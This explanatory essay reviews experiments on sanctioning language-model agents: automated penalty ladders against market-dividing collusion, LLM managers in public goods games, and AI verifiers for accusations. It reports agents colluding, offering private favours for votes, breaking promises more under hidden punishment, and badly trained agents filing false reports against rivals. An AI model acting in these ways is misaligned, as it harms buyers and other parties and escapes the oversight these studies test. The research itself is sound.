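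- a firm concentrates its production on one product

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based the thresholds on the Nash and monopoly outcomes and adjusted them in pilot runs. They preferred missing some early violations to penalising firms that were competing normally.

When the evidence crosses a threshold, the detector opens a case. The procedure in the manifest selects a change in the firm's standing and submits it to a second program, the controller. The controller checks that the manifest declares this change, that the firm's present standing allows it, and that any waiting period has passed. It then applies or refuses the change and logs the result either way. The process leaves no discretion to create new penalties or waive existing ones.

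The ladder has four steps, in order: active, warning, fined, and suspended. A warning costs nothing. Fines start at 35% of the firm's profit for the round and rise to 75% and then 100% with repeated violations, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm leaves the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire with time. A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks healthier, and it can spend the credit to lower its fine by one level. A firm can hold at most three credits, and unused credits decay over ten rounds. It cannot get relief while a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is above 0.65. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so with two firms it runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly.

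This is rule-based enforcement, but the firms saw much less of the rule than an auditor could. Their notices listed the kinds of conduct under surveillance, both firms' standings and some advice on recovery, but not the detector's thresholds. The sample notice for a firm under warning mentions possible fines and suspension without giving any amounts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether agents behave better when they can predict a sanction exactly.

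### One firm's fines

One published notice, from a market in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, lets readers reconstruct how the sanctions against Firm 2 escalated. By round 25, the firm had paid $3,028.20 in penalties, most recently $1,442.00 in round 11, and its penalty rate was 100%. These figures are consistent with three fines, each on a round profit of $1,442, of $504.70 (35%), $1,081.50 (75%) and $1,442.00 (100%). The firm must have received a warning before the first fine, because the graph has no direct step from active to fined.

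The firm was still in the penalised state fourteen rounds after its last fine. It needed two clean rounds to get relief and had none, while its rival was in good standing. Its notice still described penalties as applied to its profits at 100%, which a model could easily take to mean that it was losing everything it earned.

The amount of the fines is also odd. A profit of $1,442 is almost exactly the $1,444 a firm would earn at the Nash equilibrium, so the firm seems to have lost more than two rounds' profit without gaining anything from collusion in the rounds the software penalised. This can happen because the detector measures how firms distribute their output, not how much they earn. The fines may be a case of over-inclusion, or the firm may have been trying to divide the market and doing it badly. A single notice isn't enough to tell which, or how common such cases were.

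### Results

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model ran both firms in three configurations, and different models ran the competing firms in the other three. Each configuration had 15 runs under each regime, making 90 runs per regime.

The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 to 4, which depends on specialisation and concentration relative to their levels at the Nash equilibrium. Specialisation is the coefficient of variation of a firm's output across its products. With two products, this equals the difference between the two quantities divided by their sum, so it is about 0.27 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 for a firm that makes only one product. A run reaches tier 4, "severe", if specialisation exceeds its Nash level by more than 150%, if concentration exceeds its Nash level by more than 80%, or if specialisation exceeds its level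 by more than 100% and concentration by more than 50%.

| Average or share of 90 runs | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Specialisation above Nash (most specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Concentration above Nash | 49% | 42% | 18% |
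| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph produced a lower mean tier than either alternative in all six configurations. If it made no difference, all six differences would have the same sign only 2 times in 64, a p-value of about 0.03. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also report far smaller p-values, but they calculated those as if every run were independent, even though many runs share the same models and prompts. The more cautious p-value still supports a real effect, and the effect is large.

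The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

Over the 90 Institutional runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. At least one enforcement action occurred in 81 runs, and in those the first sanction took effect around round five on average. The threat of sanctions alone was therefore rarely enough to keep firms from incurring them. Some of the improvement probably came from models changing their behavior after a warning or fine, which they could do because they kept notes between rounds.

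The controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for enough consecutive rounds. The manifest had fixed the required number of rounds beforehand, so the controller had no choice. The restraint was probably wise in a market with two firms, because suspending one for collusion would expose buyers to higher prices than the collusion itself. During the suspension, the other firm would have a monopoly in both products and would maximise its profit by charging $72.50 for one and $77.50 for the other, compared with $63.33 for each at the Nash equilibrium.

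### Why the tiers fell

The scheme with automatic penalties worked better than a ban without penalties. None of the regimes had discretionary fines, so the experiment doesn't show how a moderator would have done with the same evidence and the same range of fines.

The governance graph differed from the ban in more than its penalties. It gave each firm fresh feedback every round, told it to diversify its products, counted its clean rounds and offered credits for recovery. Any of these might have changed the models' behaviour without a fine. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* describes a small simulation in which the wording of the prompt alone changed how quickly firms specialised. They specialised by round two under a neutral prompt about efficiency, but a prompt that stressed competition delayed even partial specialisation until round five.

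X found a similar sensitivity in the file-sharing experiment, where a detailed written rule eliminated violations without any penalty. When the prompt also included the file's original permission, 7 of 384 episodes ended in a violation. X compares prompts and software guards as complete packages, because they differed in both the information they gave agents and how they enforced the rule. The same caution applies to the market experiment. A version that kept the changing notices but collected no money would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

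Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran some tests of this kind while designing the scheme. They varied how prominent the fines were, when firms could earn credits, how long a fine level persisted and how many credits were available, but did not report the results.

The design process also gave the governance graph an advantage. The team tried several versions, discarded those that failed to reduce severe market division, and tested the best on a second family of models before settling on the final one. The reported results come from new runs made after that, so they were not simply picked as the best of many trials. But the team used a single fixed text for the written ban and did not search for better wording in the same way, so the experiment compared a tuned set of sanctions with a ban that may have been mediocre.

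### What the collusion tier misses

The detector penalises concentration and specialisation, and the collusion tier is built from the same two measures, so a firm that learns to avoid fines will tend to improve its score whether or not buyers are better off. The demand and cost figures from Lin and colleagues show how far the score and the price can diverge. In the table, both firms follow the same pattern. Each makes either equal amounts of the two products or more of the one it can make more cheaply.

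| Units from each product's cheaper and dearer producer | Price | Profit per firm per round | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 100 and 0 | $50.00 | $1,000 | 4 |

If both firms make 30 units of each product, buyers pay the full collusive price of $70, but the run still falls in tier 0. The detector might flag this, because identical quantities over several rounds are one of its signals, but the outcome measure would not. Two firms that specialise completely and produce at full capacity get the worst possible score, even though they sell at $50, well below the Nash price. Firms in this market have an innocent reason to specialise, since each makes one of the products more cheaply.

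This matters because the real runs may have looked more like the fourth row than the second. Lin and colleagues found that their firms often produced more than would maximize a monopolist's profit and settled at around 80 and 5 units. Profits in the newer experiment suggest something similar. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" that fell from 26.63 without governance to 22.13 with the graph. The figures match total profit over the whole run divided by the $2,889 that the two firms together would earn in one Nash round, minus one, so they are not percentages. On that reading, the ungoverned firms earned as much in a run as they would in 27.6 rounds at the Nash equilibrium. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original study, the firms earned a little over half of the Nash profit. Even over 30 rounds, they would have fallen short of it.

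Firms that successfully exploited buyers should have earned more than the Nash profit. The low totals are compatible with collusion in some runs or late in a run, and the models were also told to explore different strategies, which reduces profit. But without figures for prices or consumer welfare, the experiment does not show that the "severe" runs harmed buyers or that the sanctions helped them.

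The fall in profit under the governance graph is also inconclusive. Average profit per run was $13,014, or about 16%, lower than without governance, but this is partly due to the fines. If all 427 fines had been at the $200 minimum, they would have reduced profit by an average of about $950 per run. If all had been $1,442, like the largest fine in the sample notice, the reduction would have been about $6,800. The rest of the fall could come from suspensions, less collusion, or firms spreading production to goods that cost them more to make.

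The paper acknowledges that firms may learn to game its fixed thresholds. The recovery condition leaves room for this because a firm with about 77% of a product's sales still meets the concentration limit of 0.65. Concentration would then be 21% above its Nash level, which counts as moderate collusion under the tier system. Average concentration in the governed runs was 18% above Nash, but it varied too much between runs to show that firms settled near the limit. Their notices didn't state the limit, so they could have found it only by trial and error.

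### How many steps a ladder needs

A ladder of penalties can have fewer or more steps than the one in the experiment. Pierucci and colleagues compare three designs. The simplest has two states, active and suspended, so small and large violations bring the same penalty. Its designer decides only what counts as a violation, how long a suspension lasts and what a suspended agent may not do.

A three-state graph adds a warning state before suspension and needs about nine settings. An agent under warning faces closer monitoring and minor restrictions, and a further violation leads to suspension. From the warning, the agent learns that its conduct has attracted attention, and the institution learns where to look more closely. The graph also distinguishes first violations from repeated ones, but not trivial violations from serious ones.

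A four-state graph adds fines between the warning and the suspension, and a separate route back from each penalty. An agent might leave the warning state through a voluntary compliance programme, work off a fine by earning credits, and need a formal procedure to return from suspension. Penalties can then fit the case more closely, but there are at least twice as many settings to choose. The experiment's graph had a fifth state, for firms recovering through credits.

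Every extra state makes the graph harder for agents to understand and for auditors to check. It may also open a loophole, such as what Pierucci and colleagues call a zero-cost cycle, in which an agent misbehaves, receives a penalty that costs it nothing, returns to good standing and then misbehaves again. The experiment's ladder could allow this because a warning costs nothing and expires. A firm might divide the market until it is warned, comply for a few rounds and then start again.

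The spacing of the penalties matters as much as their number. A first fine of 35% on a collusive profit of $1,800 is $630, less than a firm gains from two rounds of dividing the market at $356 per round. A firm that colluded successfully for 25 rounds and received three fines, as the GPT-5 Mini firm did, would pay $3,780 and gain about $8,900. A five-round suspension would make the collusion unprofitable, because the firm would also lose at least the $7,222 it could have earned by competing. A firm that calculates this way would be deterred mainly by suspension, the last step of the ladder, which the controller used only 12 times.

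Pierucci and colleagues suggest different designs for different purposes. Markets may need fine distinctions between price experiments, tacit collusion and open cartels, while content moderation may call for quick suspensions because slow escalation allows irreversible harm. For a shared resource, the graph may have to track how much an agent has taken in total. These are reasonable conjectures, but the reported runs of the market experiment used only one graph, so they cannot show that five states worked better than two.

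They also claim that this approach becomes more attractive as the number of agents grows. In a population of 1,000 agents, checking whether each pair might misbehave together means examining 499,500 pairs. A governance graph needs only one check of its design, plus monitoring of each agent. Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, adopts this argument for financial regulation, where thousands of trading agents might interact, and proposes that regulators verify the graph instead of every trading bot.

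The saving is probably smaller than that. A regulator must verify, among other things, that the sanction exceeds the gain from a violation, and that gain depends on how many firms there are, what their costs are and how buyers respond. A fine that deters two firms from dividing a market may be too small or needlessly large after a third enters. The regulator would have to check the graph again whenever the market changed substantially.

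### Related experiments since

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the governance graph experiment. The nearest test, in Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), used two firms that set prices instead of quantities. DeepSeek-V3.1 ran both firms for 300 rounds per run. Garra compared two prompts to maximise profit, one with a warning against undermining profitability and the other with a note that lower prices can increase sales. Without regulation, prices ended above the Nash level in 76% of the 21 runs with the first prompt and 29% of the 21 runs with the second.

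Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced excessive prices but did not eliminate them. Deducting expected damages from the firms' payoffs brought prices under the profitability prompt close to the Nash level and removed the statistically significant difference between the two prompts. Adding a third seller that acted randomly was the most effective remedy and pushed prices below the Nash benchmark for that market. Garra considers the evidence preliminary, but it supports the view that changing firms' payoffs works better than changing only their prompts. It also suggests that a regulator might sometimes do better by letting in a competitor than by imposing sanctions.

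The damages in this experiment differ from the fines in the governance graph, which take a share of a firm's whole profit, including what it would have earned by competing honestly. The damages were inspired by a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge reduce it. A fine proportional to the overcharge would have spared the GPT-5 Mini firm, whose profit was no higher than the Nash level, provided its prices were also normal. Garra did not test discretion either, since a formula set the deduction.

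Language models do not collude in every market. Garra's firms set less monopolistic prices than GPT-4 had in the study that the experiment was based on. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a different kind of marketplace, where sellers undercut each other until prices fell below the cost of a unit. A collusion detector could do harm there, because two sellers who cut production at the same time to stop their losses would match the first sign on the governance graph's list, a sharp change by both firms in the same direction.

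*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that principles from human institutions may not work for AI agents and proposes testing them as hypotheses. One useful test for sanctions would keep this market, its notices and its average fines the same, but let a moderator decide some of the cases.

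## Experiments in which AI agents punish at their own discretion

No one appears to have published that test, but several research teams have let language models decide whom to punish and how severely. Most used the public goods game, a standard tool for studying cooperation among people. Their results vary with who can punish, how much punishing costs, and whether agents know before they act that they may be punished.

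### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. With N players, an endowment of e tokens each and a multiplier of m, a player who contributes c ends the round with

(e − c) + m × (total contributions) / N.

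The game poses a dilemma when m is greater than 1 but less than N. Each token in the pot then makes the group richer, but the player who gave it gets back only m/N of a token. A player who cares only about its own tokens therefore contributes nothing, and if everyone does this, they all end up poorer than if they had all contributed. Players who withhold tokens but still share in the pot are called free-riders.

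### What ten punishment tokens can deter

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added a manager to this game and called the new version the Hierarchical Game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds. The multiplier is 1.6, so a contributed token returns 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent earns 32 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes.

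One of the five agents is the manager. It sees what each worker contributed, while the workers see only the total. It may then spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, and each token takes 3 from the agent it punishes. It has another 10 tokens for rewards, each of which gives the recipient 3. The manager gets no guidance on what deserves punishment, so only the budget limits its discretion.

A worker that withholds all 20 tokens loses 6.4 from its own share of the pot, so it gains 13.6 overall. If the manager spends 5 tokens on punishing it, the worker loses 15 and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. The manager's budget covers two such punishments. If the manager splits the budget evenly among three or more free-riders, each still ends up better off than if it had contributed.

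| Workers who contribute nothing | Loss for each if the manager splits the budget evenly | Net result of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −16.4 |
| 2 | 15 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 10 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | +6.1 |

The threat therefore weakens as more workers free-ride. A worker that expects the others to contribute should contribute too, since the manager could spend its whole budget punishing that worker. If it expects the others to free-ride, its expected loss is only 7.5, so it should free-ride too. The same manager with the same budget could get full cooperation or none, depending on what the workers expect of each other.

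Punishing only some of the free-riders can solve this problem only if the workers know in advance whom the manager will punish. Suppose all four contribute nothing and the manager takes 15 from each of two workers chosen at random. Each worker then has an even chance of losing 15, so the expected loss is again 7.5 and a risk-neutral worker still free-rides.

Now suppose the manager announces that it will punish free-riders in numerical order, starting with Agent 1, until the budget runs out. Agents 1 and 2 contribute because the budget always covers punishing them. If Agents 3 and 4 work out that the unspent budget would now be used to punish them, they will contribute too. The order then deters all four workers, and the manager spends nothing. It is arbitrary, though, since Agents 3 and 4 would escape punishment if everyone free-rode. Punishing the lowest contributors first would be easier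 to defend and should work in a similar way, because any worker could escape punishment by contributing slightly more than the others. Either order is a rule about whom to punish, and a manager with discretion can abandon it at any time.

Under the game's payoff formula, the manager pays for punishment out of its own earnings. Turning a free-rider into a full contributor brings the manager 6.4 tokens a round, so it recovers the cost of a successful 5-token punishment in the next round. In the last round, it can no longer recover the cost, so a manager that maximises its own tokens will forgive everyone. Kydland and Prescott described this temptation. The manager can also free-ride, since no other agent can punish it.

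### What the manager added

Seyedin and colleagues ran the experiments with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, which they accessed in June 2026. In most experiments, one model played all five agents. An agent counted as cooperating in a round if it contributed any amount, so the cooperation rate could be 100% even if contributions were small.

Grok changed the most, cooperating 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. Qwen went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. But in this comparison, only the agents with a manager could communicate. Most of the improvement also appeared in another set of runs, where agents could communicate but had no manager.

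| Share of turns with a contribution | No communication, no manager | Communication, no manager | Communication and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

On these figures, the manager added 5 percentage points for Grok and somewhere between −6 and +14 for Qwen.

Differences of this size could easily be noise. Each setup had at most five trials, some had only two, and the paper gives no estimates of variance. It reports two sets of runs under apparently identical conditions, with no manager and no communication. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in the first set and 55.5% in the second, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% and 97%, respectively.

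Groups that mixed five of the six models are a fairer test of whether a manager helps, because their agents could communicate with each other with or without one. All six mixes cooperated 99–100% of the time with an elected manager. Without one, the mix that left out Qwen stayed at 99.5%, while the other five fell to between 80.5% and 90%. A manager therefore seems to help when a group includes agents inclined to free-ride. It isn't always necessary, since a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time without one.

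Even in the mixed groups, it is unclear whether punishment caused the cooperation. The manager could reward as well as punish, and none of the twelve experiments removed one power while keeping the other. In one experiment, a manager from one model family oversaw four workers from another, and Qwen workers cooperated more than 90% of the time. The results table lists no punishments or rewards for this experiment, but it seems to leave out some rewards. It puts the group's gain at 1,520 tokens when a Claude manager oversaw Grok workers, although full contributions can add only 12 tokens per agent per round, or 1,200 over the whole game. If the gain is measured from the endowments, as it seems to be, the managers must have paid rewards. If the table were complete, it would mean that the possibility of sanctions alone was enough, unlike in the Cournot market, where most runs involved actual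 penalties.

### Favours for votes

In some versions of the Hierarchical Game, the agents elect their manager every five rounds. Candidates make speeches and may send private messages to individual voters, and the winner can later repay voters from its reward budget. A salary of 5 tokens a round makes this worthwhile, since it brings in 25 tokens over a term. A candidate that votes for itself needs two more votes for a majority of the five, and it can give each of those voters 6 tokens at a total cost of 4 tokens.

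When the manager's job carried no salary, only Claude (20.0 per 100 turns) and Qwen (12.0) offered private deals. With the salary, Qwen's rate rose to 26.0 and Claude's to 23.8, and Gemini (7.2), DeepSeek (4.2) and Grok (1.4) also made offers. GPT-4o made none in either case. Deal-making declined when managers had to pay 3 tokens a round to hold the job. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to their end, the parties kept 18%, voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

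Not all of these offers were corrupt. The team sorted messages with pattern matching and a language model, and had not checked the categories against human judgment. One of its examples of a deal is a Qwen agent's offer to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient does the same, which is ordinary cooperation. In another, a Claude agent asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate, which is close to a campaign promise to enforce the norm. Groups managed by Claude also earned the most. The deals would undermine enforcement if managers spared free-riders in return for votes, but the published results don't measure whether they did.

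Elections rarely removed a manager. Incumbents won all 27 elections in single-model groups and 44 of 48 in mixed groups, and all four changes were between Grok and Claude. Challengers tended to split the opposition vote. Voters may also have had little reason to want a change, since mixed groups with an elected manager already cooperated almost all the time.

### Hidden and anonymous punishment

An enforcer with discretion may be able to keep its decisions secret. Seyedin and colleagues compared three levels of visibility. Under transparent punishment, every agent saw who lost tokens, how many and why. Under hidden punishment, only the punished agent knew. Under anonymous punishment, the punished agent saw its loss but received no explanation, although it could guess that the manager was responsible.

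The outcome was how often agents broke public promises about their contributions. A promise counted as broken if the actual contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. The effect depended on the model:

- Claude's rate rose from 0% under transparent punishment to 0.6% under hidden and 2.0% under anonymous punishment.
- Grok's rose from 0% to 2.6% and then 4.3%.
- GPT-4o's rose from 0% under transparent to 2.4% under anonymous punishment.
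- DeepSeek's was 0% throughout.
- Qwen's barely changed, at 21.4% under transparent and 21.7% under anonymous punishment.
- Gemini's was 4.2% under transparent punishment, 11.3% under hidden and 7.3% under anonymous.

Most of these changes are tiny. Five trials of 20 rounds with five agents contain 500 turns, so a rate of 2.4% means at most 12 broken promises. The figures for the transparent condition also come from a different experiment, and the paper's list of setups for this test includes only four of the six models. The results for Claude, Grok and GPT-4o are therefore only weak evidence that secret sanctions deter less because other agents cannot learn from them.

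Visibility may also affect the punisher. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) simulated people with language models that had personas and reasoned about their partners' thoughts. These agents' rate of punishing selfish behaviour differed by 16 percentage points between public and private conditions. The paper uses this gap to estimate how much punishment depends on concern for reputation, and presents the figure as a prediction to test on people. If AI enforcers behave the same way, publishing their decisions would change both how often they punish and what other agents learn.

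### Punishment by peers

A manager has a clear responsibility to punish, but when any agent may punish any other, each has a reason to leave the job to someone else. The punisher bears the burden alone, while the whole group benefits if the free-rider starts contributing.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would take on this cost. Seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Every round, they chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Each punishment token took 3 from its target, and each reward token gave 1. The agents could not communicate, and the experimenters shuffled their labels every round so that no agent could build a reputation.

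If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that withholds 20 tokens gains about 15.4. Deterring it takes 6 punishment tokens, or one from each of its peers. If one peer doesn't punish and the other five assign one token each, the free-rider loses 15 and still makes a small net gain.

Most of the conventional language models cooperated anyway. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time, close to the results of an earlier experiment with people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens and chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time. Its explanations often included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The models date from early 2025, and two of the reasoning configurations had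 only one run each, so the results are weak evidence about later reasoning models.

People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished, with 0 to 0.88 punishments per reward. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys 4 tokens, including the one its sender spends, so a group that already cooperates has good reason to avoid punishment. The models' preference for rewards therefore need not mean that they failed to understand deterrence.

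Because the agents chose their own groups, the experiment does not show that the power to punish caused the cooperation. Cooperative models may have preferred the group with sanctions. GPT-4o joined that group 97.5% of the time and contributed 13.7 tokens on average, with almost no punishment. The o3-mini model, at its medium reasoning setting, always joined but contributed only 11.1.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with and without punishment. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every contributed token returned 0.4 to each player. In one condition, each agent could then assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. In the benchmark human experiments, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With Alibaba's Qwen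 2.5 models, it lowered them at all six model sizes tested, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

One likely reason is that the agents did not know they could be punished. The prompts that Teo reproduces never mention punishment when they ask agents how much to contribute. They list past contributions and earnings, so an agent might at most notice that it had earned less than expected. By contrast, the workers in the Hierarchical Game read that a manager could punish or reward them, and the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* read about sanctions before choosing a group. A penalty cannot deter a first violation if agents learn about it only afterward, and even then they may not connect it with what they did.

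At three of the six model sizes, the agents also gave more punishment to players who contributed more, while the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors. Punishing contributors more often than free-riders makes p − q negative in the deterrence condition (p − q)S ≥ Δπ, so the sanction encourages free-riding. The pattern changed with model size and with the name given to the penalty, and Teo regards it as a secondary finding that needs replication. The software also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't read an answer.

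| | Seyedin and colleagues | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Teo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can punish | One manager | Members of the group with sanctions | Every agent |
| Gain from withholding 20 tokens | 13.6 | 15.4 if all seven join | 12 |
| Whole tokens needed to deter it | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Punisher's gain per round if a free-rider contributes fully | 6.4 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Agents know about punishment when contributing | Yes | Yes | Not from the published prompts |
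| Agents can communicate | Yes, in the runs with a manager | No | No |

Punishment in Teo's experiment plausibly failed because of what the agents knew, whom they punished, and the limited ability of the smaller models. The incentives alone do not explain the failure, since a free-rider there gains the least and a successful punisher recovers the most.

Results from people may be a poor guide to how such agents behave over several rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve openly available models in several games, including a public goods game much like Teo's. Eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to people's, but none matched people's contributions by the end. The agents could also be sensitive to trivial details. Reversing the order of two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation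 rate by 58 percentage points.

### Penalties that agents write for themselves

Agents that can design their own institutions may choose not to punish each other directly. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on through discussion with rules produced by evolutionary search. In 30 runs across three environments, the agents never agreed on a rule that required an agent to give up its own resources to punish a peer. They did agree on many penalties for the simulation or an overseer to administer. The evolved rules included peer punishment.

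In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents manage a shared fishery by writing laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed voters a preview of its effects. Laws that won a majority ran automatically every round and could limit catches, impose penalties or expel an agent. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the community lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but this result loses statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. When there were too few fish for everyone, making laws brought no significant improvement.

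The votes on expulsion are more informative about discretion. Rehm repeatedly had agents vote on versions of the same law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters saw the full program. The agents were far more willing to adopt a harsh rule for the future than to apply it to someone now. An enforcer with discretion always decides about a particular agent, so it may be more lenient than the same model would be when writing a rule.

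The results warrant caution because the versions differed in timing as well as in whether the preview named anyone. Expulsion in this game also often served to leave more fish for the others, not to penalise a violation, so voters had better reasons for mercy than most enforcers do. The experiment did not compare the automatic laws with a discretionary punisher, since no condition let an agent punish others directly.

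### Automatic removal compared with an AI verifier

No published study appears to compare an automatic penalty with an AI punisher in the same public goods game, but two come close. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a shared-resource model in which a formula determines punishment, except when the agents are language models, which use their own judgment. Because the type of agent changes along with the type of punishment, the study cannot separate their effects. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned each agent a strategy for cooperating and punishing. The models followed these strategies without error, so they had no real discretion to compare with a rule.

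In the closest comparison, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested different ways of handling accusations. Their agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or managed a fishery for 15 rounds. Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report each other for violations. Half the agents were ordinary models, while the rest were more likely to break the norms because of either their instructions or training on unrelated bad advice and insecure code.

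The simplest mechanism automatically removed any agent that someone reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the reports differed because overfishing by others reduced the agents' own catch, whereas in the other two environments they benefited from removing any competitor. Agents used their discretion over whom to accuse well when their own interests matched the purpose of the norm.

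In the second mechanism, a small language model checked the accused agent's recent actions for a violation. Three other mechanisms built on this check. One removed the accuser if the model rejected the report, and the other two used a formula to give less weight to accusers with a record of false reports.

The score below compares how quickly a mechanism removes bad agents with how quickly it removes good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The results are for the badly trained agents, averaged over eight runs.

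| What leads to removal | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A report that the AI verifier upholds | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same, but a rejected report removes the accuser | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| The same verifier, with reports weighted by the accuser's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same weighting, with rising penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

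Across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, the AI verifier did better than automatic removal in 11 and had the same score, to two decimal places, in the other. The last mechanism in the table came first or second in 11 of the 12. It gives each accuser a reliability score of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of reports the verifier has upheld, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new accuser starts at 2/3, which is just enough to make the verifier look at a case. With k at 3, one false report halves the score to 1/3, so the verifier will not act on that agent's next accusation unless another report supports it. A second false report cuts the score to 1/6. This is a graduated sanction on accusers, and a formula applies it, although the verifier still decides which reports were false.

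Ye and Steinhardt's results support using judgment over automatic removal when the trigger is an unverified accusation. They are weaker evidence about rules with more reliable triggers, such as the marketplace's limit of 100 requests an hour, which depends on a count in its own log that a competitor cannot change by complaining. The verifier's discretion was also narrow, because it decided whether an agent had broken a norm but could not choose a lighter penalty than removal.

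The scoring method may also have favored the verifier. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents had really broken the norms, so a mechanism that relied on a language model could score better by making the same mistakes. A more expensive model agreed with GPT-5 mini on 81–89% of the agents. The scores measure only whom each mechanism removed, so they do not show whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

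## Experiments on AI judges and on rules turned into code

Ye and Steinhardt's verifier added a language model's judgment to an otherwise automatic procedure. A platform could instead try to avoid case-by-case judgment by turning the norm itself into code. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, tested how much discretion this removes.

### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

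Shay and colleagues used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then gave the data to 52 programmers. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program to detect speeding and issue mock tickets. The Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that speeding is a strict liability offence, which means that a driver who speeds is liable whatever the reason. The program would therefore seem to need only the car's speed and the limit.

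For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Some of the variation came from the instructions, since Shay and colleagues asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a software specification that had passed legal review, which reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

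*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) excerpts a paper that describes some of the choices the programmers faced. They had to decide whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence, and whether a longer stretch was more serious. A police officer with a speed gun does not face these questions, because the officer cannot track a car continuously.

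The choices can matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, a ticket costs $100, and a driver goes 3 mph over the limit for two separate five-minute stretches.

| How the program counts | Tickets | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 600 | $60,000 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 | $200 |
| Every trip with any speeding | 1 | $100 |
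| Every stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 | $0 |

All four programs are deterministic, and a programmer could defend any of them as enforcing the speed limit, though most people would find the first absurd.

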